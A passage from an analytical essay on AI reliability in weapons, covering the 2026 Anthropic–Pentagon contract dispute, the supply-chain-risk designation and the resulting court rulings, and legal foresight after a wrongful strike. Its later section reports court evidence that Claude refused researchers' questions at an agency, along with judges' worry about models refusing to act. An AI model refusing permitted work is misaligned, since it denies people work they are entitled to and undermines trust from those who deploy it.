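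The worry about misleading numbers is fair, but it applies to some research more than to other research. Li and colleagues' results give a lawyer grounds to reject a supplier's claim that its seeker will recognise unfamiliar objects. Critics would be right to distrust a research programme whose findings never led anyone to refuse a weapon or narrow its use.

### "Not reliable enough"

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic barred military customers from using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that today's frontier systems, the kind his company builds, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He allowed that such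 weapons may prove critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on improving reliability.

Hegseth answered on X the next day, demanding "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose and accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post. It also records that he had called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting three days earlier, but said that other vendors had never raised them.

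The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was not about any announced weapon. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. As of April, there was no public evidence of a frontier model inside such a weapon, and Congress had passed no law on the reliability of the department's AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

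The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made its own argument about reliability. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box under a hostile party's control. The district court found little in the record to support this. Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has deployed it, and the model doesn't change by itself, though its error rate can still rise as the world around it changes. In August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

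A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

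Amodei worried that a model would select the wrong target, while the appeals court worried that one would refuse to act. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that includes Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. In a proportionality judgement, a wrong strike adds civilian harm and a refusal takes away military advantage. A seeker that abstains from unfamiliar objects refuses by design, so a buyer who shares the judges' worry may resist the safeguard. That resistance should ease if engineers can predict how often the seeker will abstain, because a commander who knows that one munition in twenty will break off can launch a few more.

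Amodei's statement is limited as evidence because it contains no error rate and concerns large general-purpose models, which are very different from a small network that sorts vehicles. Anthropic also had a position to defend in a negotiation, although the company says the designation that followed has cost it billions of dollars in business. The statement does offer foresight by type, which could count in law after a bad strike. Under the test from Galić's case, a reasonably well-informed person could be expected to know of a developer's public warning. An army that let one of those models select targets would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to fail. If the army used a newer model and said that the warning no longer applied, it would need test results to show why.
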